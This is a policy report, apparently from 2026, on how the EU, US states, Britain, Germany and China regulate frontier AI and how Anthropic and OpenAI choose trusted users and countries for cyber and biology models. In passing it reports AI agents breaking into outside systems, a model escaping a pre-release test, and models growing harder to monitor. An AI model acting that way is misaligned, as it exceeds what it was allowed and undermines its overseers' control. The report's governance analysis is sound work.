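The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 and asked developers of systemic-risk models extra questions (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On September 11, after reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems, a Commission spokesman told journalists that developers should "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall a model in an extreme case (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

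By October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). In November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

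A gap in the law may hinder the investigations. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it is unclear how it applies to the Hugging Face break-in. A company may have to notify the Commission of a model months before launch, but it is unclear what the Commission can do if the model escapes from a test in the meantime.

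EU law can cover a model even if the company never releases it. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission treats a model as on the EU market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a product or service it sells. A model that wrote the code for a company's products might qualify, but one used only in a hacking test probably would not.

When Anthropic limited Mythos to selected partners in April, CMS found it unclear whether the Act would cover a model that was unavailable in the EU but was used to attack computers there. It was also unclear whether the AI Office had been able to examine Mythos.

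The AI Office has few people for this work. Soares reported in July that it had 145 staff, with 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank, thinks the EU needs at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, as Lawfare notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

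A small staff has to rely largely on what developers report. In November, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell told EU leaders in a letter that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to check computing-power figures and test results, and to move from information requests to evaluations, fines and withdrawals where needed.

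Their criticism identifies the main weakness of the European system. The law is more open than the American review and gives officials real powers, but an official who cannot repeat a company's test has little basis for using them. Political pressure also makes these powers harder to use. When Brussels announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate.

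### California, New York and Washington

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The strictest duties apply to those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, so a well-funded start-up with few sales could train an equally capable model and face lighter rules.

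The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute to the incident, for example by giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and not punish whistleblowers. They must report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The review under the US executive order does not clearly cover internal use.

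California lets each company set its own thresholds but can sue a company that ignores its published thresholds. Critics alleged that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required, which, if true, may have broken state law. Unfortunately, the law also gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, since these reduce the risk of being sued.

CMS points out that the law does not explicitly ban releasing a model with catastrophic risks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which CMS calls "hardly a major disincentive". For a company with billions in revenue, a lawsuit that exposed its safety records could do more harm than the fine by driving away customers and damaging its reputation.

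The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it covered some models distilled from larger ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, and the ban on release was dropped.

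The New York law takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state reviews models before release, so developers receive no designation that they could appeal. A developer that disputes that the law applies to it can argue this if the state sues.

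The Trump administration wants a single federal policy to replace state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also told officials to draft legislation to override many of those laws, and to try to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws they considered burdensome.

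An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress has to override the law, or a court has to strike it down. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The new Congress will probably be less willing to remove the state rules without replacing them with federal safety duties.

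### Britain and Germany

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has published some of the most detailed tests of frontier models, but it has no legal power over the models. It tests unreleased models because developers agree to share them. If the institute found that a model could break into well-defended networks, it could warn the developer and ministers, but it could not delay the launch.

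The British government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but by the start of 2026 it had not put a bill before Parliament, so testing remained voluntary. Companies may share more with testers who cannot fine them, and the institute can change its tests without amending a regulation. However, a developer can refuse to be tested, give the institute too little time, or withdraw access after an unwelcome result.

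The EU's AI Act gives the Commission the exclusive power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. A national body such as Germany's new institute can therefore test a model and advise, but it cannot put the model in the systemic-risk category or order its withdrawal. The Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate models, so German testers could help make up for the AI Office's lack of staff.

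### China

China comes closest to requiring approval before launch, but its concern is with services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Under interim rules from 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering such a generative AI service to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the system with its local offices. The rules do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China.

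The assessment deals mostly with what a service will write. China's basic security requirements, issued in 2024, list 31 risks, most of which concern banned political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. One test requires a service to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse.

Unlike a capability evaluation, the Chinese test counts a refusal as a success, so a model that is excellent at hacking could still pass if it declined the right questions. A company that fails can correct its service and apply again. Chinese law generally allows people to challenge officials' decisions through administrative review or in court, although a company that depends on the regulator's goodwill has good reason not to.

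Chinese authorities address more severe dangers mainly through guidance. The second version of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from September 2025, warns that people could use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that humans could lose control of advanced systems. The framework is not binding, and it sets no measured threshold at which a developer must stop.

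The most detailed Chinese work on thresholds comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. In 2025 it proposed "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. For the February 2026 version of this work, Liu and colleagues at the laboratory tested eight models from Chinese companies and five from American ones.

The hacking tests used capture-the-flag challenges to estimate how much a model would help a human attacker, and 32 simulated environments to see whether it could complete attacks alone. The models quickly solved easy and medium challenges but consistently failed those that needed long planning or difficult analysis of unfamiliar programs. When a first attempt went wrong, they seldom found and corrected the mistake.

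The challenges are weak evidence of uplift, because the models worked on them without a human partner. The results also went out of date quickly. The researchers stopped testing at the end of January, and in April Anthropic reported that Mythos had solved every task in Cybench, the benchmark the challenges came from.

Their framework also covers biological and chemical weapons, but the February update contained no new tests for these. It added work on deception, manipulation, self-replication and AI agents that change their behaviour as they gain experience. The laboratory can publish a warning about any of these risks, but a Chinese developer has no legal duty to act on it.

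## How are trusted users chosen?

Apart from export controls, few laws govern which customers a developer may trust with a dangerous capability. Anthropic and OpenAI make most of these choices themselves. They sell a model to the public with strong safeguards and offer the same model, or a closely related one, with weaker safeguards to people they have vetted.

### One model at several levels

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable, but Anthropic offers Mythos only to vetted security teams and life scientists.

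Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ in how strictly their classifiers screen requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* describes how the classifiers worked when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable answered requests for ordinary programming help. If the classifiers flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry as too risky, they passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that was not capable enough to complete it. Vetted users of Mythos 5 could get the stronger model's answer to some of the same requests.

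An Anthropic manager told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so some legitimate scientific and security work would also go to the weaker model. The public loses little outside the sensitive subjects. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened.

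Relaxing the classifiers may not be enough, because the model itself can also refuse. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's models complied with advanced hacking requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual protections, and only 2% after OpenAI removed the outer filters for vetted users. OpenAI had to train a separate version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less, and it completed 95%. The test covered only advanced requests, so removing the filters may help vetted users more in everyday defensive work.

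Anthropic also lets people benefit from Mythos without giving them direct access. In August, it began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer, because the riskiest behaviour occurs when a malicious user can steer the model directly. A list of flaws would still help an attacker who scanned code that other organisations use.

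### From Glasswing to open applications

Project Glasswing began in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave roughly 50 organisations access for defensive work. They included Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries. Many of them worked in power, water, healthcare or communications.

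Anthropic chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member also had to meet security requirements. Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders cannot easily check how well it applied its criteria. SiliconANGLE cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those given access.

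By June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and volunteer programmers to need such tools, far more than it could select one by one. It already had an application scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, for its weaker models. In October it divided the program into three tiers and added Mythos to all of them.

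OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI also vets users of GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for biology. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, OpenAI's guide to Daybreak, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

| Scheme | Who may join | What the company checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
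| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | Organisations that Anthropic selects | Importance of their software, and their security | Mythos models for defensive work |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Identity or business registration, the work they do, login security | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that flaws are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, with up to 75 users | The same, plus proof of professional testing work, staff background checks and control of devices | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
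| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, with up to 25 users | An in-depth review with the US government, and authority to test critical systems | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and bank transfers |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Identity, purpose, risk, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity | Fewer refusals on some general models |
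| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses and other organisations | The same factors, at the level of the organisation | Fewer refusals on the strongest models, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Organisations, and laboratories at US universities | Identity, research purpose, governance, security and controls on insiders | Specialised biology models, in two tiers |

Anthropic is moving Glasswing members into Specialized Access without requiring them to reapply for current models. According to the October edition of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic may turn an organisation away if it cannot confirm what the organisation does, or if it fears that someone could divert the capability or legally compel the organisation to share it. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

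Google released 3.5 Flash Cyber early to the US government as a preview for officials, and security teams cannot apply to join the preview.

### Access for biologists

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program leaves the biology safeguards in place, so a laboratory needs separate approval through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which relaxes them for vetted researchers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company restricts biology because Fable 5 can outperform experts on some complex tasks, an ability that could help someone develop either a treatment or a weapon. The life sciences program was invite-only in September, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1*, but researchers can now apply.

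OpenAI first limited GPT-Rosalind to vetted companies in the United States. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery* names Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher among them. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* that by June OpenAI had opened applications to eligible organisations worldwide.

OpenAI's *Request access* form asks for research with a clear public benefit, a named person responsible for safety, and controls that limit the model to staff with an approved need. The applicant must also pass a government ID check. OpenAI then assigns the organisation to Discovery, for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, or to Research, which includes the most capable models. It monitors Discovery users more strictly, perhaps because it has examined them less closely.

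Organisations that need only OpenAI's general models for biology can apply to a different scheme. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, they must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. Unless the law forbids it, they must also cover OpenAI's costs if their breach of the terms harms someone else.

### Records, withdrawal and appeals

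Anthropic normally requires members of its cyber program to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers, so that it can look for misuse. For Mythos, it keeps them for 30 days by default. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and people can review the flags. Some organisations with confidential data are exempt, and Anthropic stores nothing when they use the models. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers keep the records on their own systems while its automated monitors check them.

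OpenAI also monitors Daybreak users, and approval does not by itself exempt them from data retention.

Both companies can take access away. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An organisation that exceeds its limit of Red Team or Specialized users loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. OpenAI removes individuals from Daybreak if they switch off the required account security or move to a plan that does not qualify. They may have to prove their identity again to regain access. OpenAI can also suspend users of its general biology scheme without a refund.

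Applicants have little recourse if a company refuses them. In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* acknowledged that the company would sometimes decline eligible people, and offered an appeal form. By December, the guidance no longer mentioned the form and said that unsuccessful applicants could reapply after seven days. OpenAI tells individuals that its support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. GPT-Rosalind applicants can ask support about a decision, but OpenAI does not promise a new review.

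On OpenAI's user forum, one person says in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* that they passed the identity check but were still refused, and that support could not find out why. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, another says they lost access after more than a month because of a technical fault, and were ruled ineligible when they reapplied. A few posts cannot show how common such cases are, but OpenAI has confirmed that a fault of its own led it to remove some individual Blue accounts. It told those users that reapplying would not guarantee getting their accounts back.

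### What happens when a check makes mistakes

Suppose 100,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are malicious. The company's check catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones.

| | Malicious | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 | 99,900 |
| Refused | 90 | 4,995 |
| Accepted | 10 | 94,905 |

Ten malicious people get in, and the company refuses about 5,000 honest ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 refused applicants, or fewer than 2%, are malicious, so a refusal is very weak evidence against anyone. The check is still useful because it cuts the malicious share from one in 1,000 applicants to about one in 9,500 accepted users.

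A stricter check might catch 99% of malicious applicants but reject 20% of honest ones. It would let in one malicious applicant instead of ten, but refuse 19,980 honest ones, about 15,000 more than the looser check would. Stopping nine more malicious people could be worth that if each could attack a power grid, but probably not if they could only analyse malware a little faster. It therefore makes sense to use a quick check for basic access and a slower one for exploit development. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks.

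If people could reapply and the check's mistakes were random, a malicious applicant who tried once a week would have about a 52% chance of getting in within seven weeks (1 − 0.9⁷). An honest applicant would almost certainly succeed by the second attempt. But the company can compare a new application with the old one, which makes repeated attempts less useful to an attacker. Honest people may also fail for the same reason each time, such as an unusual identity document or a missing certificate.

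Reapplying helps most when applicants know what went wrong. OpenAI has a reason to keep its checks secret, since a detailed explanation would teach malicious applicants how to pass. But the secrecy also prevents honest applicants from correcting a mistake. A human reviewer could look at extra evidence without revealing the whole method, but this would take staff time.

### Insiders and stolen accounts

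Vetting checks who applied for access, but someone else may be using the account a month later. An honest employee can also turn malicious, or sell access to an outsider. If 200 organisations each filled all 25 of their places in Anthropic's highest tier, 5,000 people would have access to its least restricted models. If one in 1,000 were willing to misuse that access, there would be five such people, even if Anthropic had assessed every organisation correctly.

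The companies use technical controls to make it harder to steal access. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to log in with a physical security key, so a stolen password is not enough. Anthropic requires members of its cyber program who use API keys, the codes that let software connect to the model, to replace them at least every seven days, so a thief who copied one would lose access within a week. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will no longer accept long-lived keys.

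These controls do little to stop an employee who logs in normally. Background checks and user limits reduce the number of people who could cause harm, and monitoring may catch those who try. Monitoring is difficult in security work because an authorised test can look just like a crime. A request to break into a bank's network is legitimate if the bank ordered the test, so Anthropic asks in-house and government testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

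Even a trustworthy, expert user can lose control of a model, as OpenAI did with its own models in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse, and advises customers to run them in isolated environments and review risky actions before the model takes them.

### Small firms and independent researchers

Individuals can get only the lowest tier of either company's cyber scheme. An independent researcher approved for Daybreak Blue gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but still faces the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model. In September, OpenAI said that Blue users would get access to Astra for advanced security work after a small group of testers did. In late November, OpenAI was still working on this, but organisations with Red access could already use Astra for such work.

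Cyber defenders of all sizes have complained about safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that frontier models were often refusing requests from many of them. A large company can apply for a higher tier, but a lone researcher may have to use a weaker model or give up on the task.

Anthropic has tried to make Red Team Access possible for small testing firms. A firm can qualify with a recent credit for discovering a publicly listed flaw, which takes skill and time but no money. A firm without such a credit or industry accreditation needs at least a year of business registration, two testers with recognised certificates, public information about its services and a recent example of its work. Two experienced testers who left a large company last month to start their own firm would not meet these requirements, because the firm would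 not have been registered for a year, even if they were better than many of the people approved.

Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems, which is a further obstacle for consultants. Under Anthropic's scheme, a security firm needs separate permission for each service it offers to clients. Daybreak prohibits work for outside customers, and OpenAI directs such firms to a partner program. These limits make misuse easier to trace, but many small organisations have no security team and depend on outside firms.

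### The value of getting in early

Early access gives an organisation time to repair its software and can also help it commercially. A security company that finds more flaws than its competitors can win their customers, and some companies use their approval as a selling point. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported the firm's acceptance into Anthropic's program as company news.

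OpenAI's partners include Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Cloudflare, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. In August, Anthropic was working with selected partners to build Mythos into their security products. In October, it was still not reviewing general applications from companies that wanted to sell products built on their cyber access. By December, it had begun to accept some of these applications, so the partners probably had a head start of several months.

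A good reason to begin with large companies is that their repairs also protect people who could never have got access to Mythos. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update is safer. The argument is weaker for a company that sells security services, because most of the benefit goes to its own customers. A developer that wanted to protect the most people could give access to code owners first, then to competing security firms all at once.

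Anthropic also has a commercial interest in who is chosen. It sells Claude Security, which received Mythos 5 on August 21, when the partners' versions were still "coming soon". So Anthropic decides when other security businesses can use a model that already powers its own product. This does not show that Anthropic favours itself, and its own product was probably the easiest to control. But a rejected competitor has no independent body to appeal to. OpenAI says that buying a subscription or signing a contract does not guarantee access to Daybreak, which at least rules out an automatic advantage for its biggest customers.

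### Published criteria for trusted partners

The US government influences some of these choices. Under Executive Order 14409, officials can help developers choose trusted partners, and Anthropic and the government jointly review every new applicant for Specialized Access. Vigliarolo (2026) reported in *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* that this influence worried policy experts.

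The Federation of American Scientists objects that the order contains no criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can assess whether an organisation is eligible. Its proposal, by Mingyan Liu, would have NIST consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. For example, a rule could make any operator of a water system serving more than a million people eligible if it met a stated security standard. An operator that officials turned away could show that it met the rule, and a politically connected company that did no such work would find it harder to get in.

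Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* points out that the government already assesses drugs, vehicles and environmental permits more openly, using some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or journalists can later examine.

Published criteria could help hostile groups design a convincing front company. An intelligence service could, for example, register a testing firm, hire two certified staff and wait a year. Anthropic evidently considers this risk manageable, because it already publishes detailed requirements for Red Team Access. It prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a listing in a public registry, and warns that a screenshot usually won't be enough.

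A more serious difficulty is that organisations with important functions are not necessarily secure. A rural hospital may badly need help finding flaws but be unable to protect its accounts. Thieves could get the model through the hospital if the criteria ignored security, but requiring strong security would exclude some of the organisations that most need help. A product that returns only repairs might serve such a hospital better than direct access to the model.

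Function-based criteria could also leave out independent researchers and volunteer programmers, who may find serious flaws without running any essential service. The criteria also don't set the order in which eligible organisations are reviewed. If 10,000 organisations qualified and officials could review only 200 a month, the last would wait more than four years. NIST would need to publish an order of priority as well, or officials could still favour particular companies by reviewing them first.

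Liu's proposal would apply only to partners chosen under the executive order and would leave the companies' other schemes unchanged. Toh and Jain (2026) go further in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, proposing that an independent body set and oversee the tiers of access. Such a body would have no products to protect, and it could hear appeals. It would need enough staff to decide quickly, since a defender dealing with an attack cannot wait months for a decision that Anthropic now aims to make in two days.

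## How are trusted countries chosen?

An organisation that passes every security check may still be refused a model because of the country it is in. The outcome depends on the developer's country list, US export law and, for the strongest models of 2026, talks between the developer, the White House and foreign officials.

### Company lists and the ownership rule

Developers first decide where they will sell. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* lists nearly 190 places from which customers may use its API, the connection that lets other software send requests to a model. The list omits China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela, but it includes some countries that are not American allies, such as Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen. OpenAI may block or suspend the account of anyone who uses the service, or offers it to others, from outside the listed places.

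Anthropic also bars commercial customers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, RTÉ notes. In September 2025, it extended the ban to some companies elsewhere because, according to its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), firms from barred countries had kept using its models through subsidiaries abroad. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report that a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore were getting round controls this way. An observer quoted in Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese owned entities* (2025) called the new rule the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major US AI company.

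Anthropic's rule covers any organisation controlled through ownership by an unsupported region, wherever it operates. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from such regions. Anthropic's reason is that laws in these regions, such as China's, can force a company to share data or help the intelligence services, even if its managers object. Anthropic also fears that such companies would use its models to train their own.

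Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Dublin. Multiplying the shares gives the Beijing company only 36% of the Dublin firm. But it controls the holding company, which controls the firm, so Anthropic would probably refuse the firm under the wider wording about control. A Chinese citizen who founded and wholly owns a firm in Paris would pass the 50% test, because no company in China owns any of it. The rule is based on who can give a business orders, which is a better guide to the danger Anthropic describes than anyone's citizenship.

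Being on Anthropic's list of supported countries gives a country access only to the ordinary models. The technology site tbreak pointed out in its coverage of Claude Fable 5.1 that the United Arab Emirates is on the list for both the chatbot and the API, but only US organisations could then use Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer safeguards.

### Country groups and the AI Diffusion Rule

US export regulations sort countries into lettered groups. Group A contains members of international control agreements and close partners. Group D contains countries that raise concerns, for example because they have missile programmes or are under a US arms embargo. Group E contains countries that the United States embargoes or considers sponsors of terrorism. An exporter looks up both the item and the country to find out whether it needs a licence. The groups are public, so foreign buyers can usually work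 out how the rules apply to them before ordering.

The military-intelligence rule, which the Commerce Department cited in its June 2026 order against Anthropic, is narrower. It covers the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, Myanmar and Cambodia. Cambodia is also on OpenAI's list of supported countries, so a shop in Phnom Penh can use the API even though American exporters may not supply Cambodian military intelligence.

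In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published a more ambitious scheme called the AI Diffusion Rule. It dealt mainly with advanced chips and put every country in one of three tiers:

- The top tier was the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which faced few limits.
- The bottom tier was about two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, plus Macau, which could expect refusals.
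- The middle tier was everyone else, with caps on how much computing power each country could import.

Only ten of the EU's 27 members made the top tier. Poland and Portugal were in the middle tier, along with India, Israel and Switzerland. India's position was odd because the ordinary export regulations had placed it in the same favoured subgroup as Britain and Japan since 2018.

The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have needed a licence to send these weights abroad, with exemptions for companies from the top tier. Mayer Brown notes that this covered the weights and not the models themselves. A customer in Mumbai could still have sent requests to a model in Virginia, even if the developer had no licence to copy its weights to a data centre in Mumbai.

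In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. One of its objections was that the tiers insulted dozens of friendly countries. When Anthropic announced Mythos eleven months later, the United States had no published rule on which countries could use a frontier model.

### Who received Mythos in 2026

Without such a rule, access spread through separate negotiations. Britain got access early, and its AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview in April. According to Quartz (2026), AISI also helped test Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* reports that some British financial institutions had access by the start of June.

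The EU had to press for access to Mythos. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded it, and Anthropic and the European Commission held four or five meetings without agreement. According to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026), Commission officials were due in San Francisco on May 28 to make their request in person. According to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026), Anthropic that weekend offered a place in Project Glasswing to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which would make it the first EU body with access.

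Anthropic did not name the countries when it added about 150 organisations to the project on June 2. Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026) repeats a list from the Financial Times, the source of most of what outsiders know.

| Recipient | Access during 2026 | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AISI | Tested Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, but did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release | Confirmed |
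| British financial institutions | Some had access by early June | Press report |
| ENISA | Received an offer at the end of May and was testing Mythos 5 by September 10 | Confirmed by the European Commission |
| Organisations in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium and Sweden | Places in the June expansion | Financial Times report |
| Organisations in Japan and South Korea | Places in the June expansion, with Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom among the Korean ones | Financial Times report |
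| Organisations in India | Places in the June expansion | Financial Times report |
| Organisations in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland | Places in the June expansion | Financial Times report |
| NATO | A place in the June expansion | Financial Times report |

Anthropic described the expansion as giving access to organisations, not national governments, so Outlook Business' *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI and What Does India's Access Mean?* can mislead when it says Anthropic would "grant India access". Each new organisation also had to meet security requirements before it could use the model. The June export order then interrupted access, and when Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to US organisations, it was still working with the government on access for foreign ones.

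ENISA waited about three months between the offer and its first tests. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* attributes the delay to the export order and to long arguments over the nature and scope of access. The order lasted only 18 days, so it cannot explain the whole delay, although the government's continuing say over foreign partners may have added to it. Security on the European side was also an issue, and Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes a source as saying that the two sides still had to agree on a framework for "secure access". ENISA is allowed to use the model only for defence.

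OpenAI was quicker than Anthropic to offer its models to the EU. It gave the European Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was still under pressure over Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. By September, ENISA had also received GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra, a Commission spokesperson confirmed (Newman 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*).

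### When Washington objected

The US government had tried to slow the spread of Mythos before the June order. In April, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving the model to about 70 more companies, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* cites an unnamed official and gives security and computing power as the reasons. Anthropic replied in a statement to Axios that "compute is not a constraint" (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

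About a month later, Anthropic announced an expansion twice as large. The company says the expansion followed weeks of collaboration with several groups, including the US government, but it doesn't say the government approved the list. Either officials changed their minds or Anthropic went ahead without fully resolving their objections.

There is little evidence of a separate policy against the G7, the group of large advanced economies. On June 16, Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic’s most advanced* (2026) relayed a report that the administration would refuse G7 members the newest models. The export order then in force already barred every foreigner, so the refusal may have been just an application of that order.

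The best-documented objection concerned Britain. In September, the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, credits the story to Politico and adds that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and called this the policy for "every new frontier model". But AISI had helped to test Mythos 5 before its launch in June, so either the US government had tested that model first or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

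Anthropic appears to have complied. It released Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations and did not give it to AISI, whose director acknowledged the lack of access. Anthropic lost a useful pre-release check as well as British goodwill. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that AISI's earlier findings had led Anthropic to change its safeguards. A later review can still find problems, but only after the model is in use.

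The administration reversed the request within weeks, according to an October 11 Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the White House nor the two companies had confirmed the reversal at the time. Anthropic now offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations through its verification programs and no longer describes the model as open only to Americans.

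### The criteria in use

Officials and companies have used four main criteria, though nobody has published a document that combines them.

One criterion is alliance with the United States. Of the 14 countries on the Financial Times list, 12 were in the top tier of the abandoned Diffusion Rule. The exceptions are Switzerland and India. This overlap does not prove that anyone consulted the old tiers, since the same countries also have large software industries. The administration's idea of an ally also seems to be changing. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) argues that shared values and security interests are no longer enough, and that the White House now asks how a partner can help the United States win the AI race.

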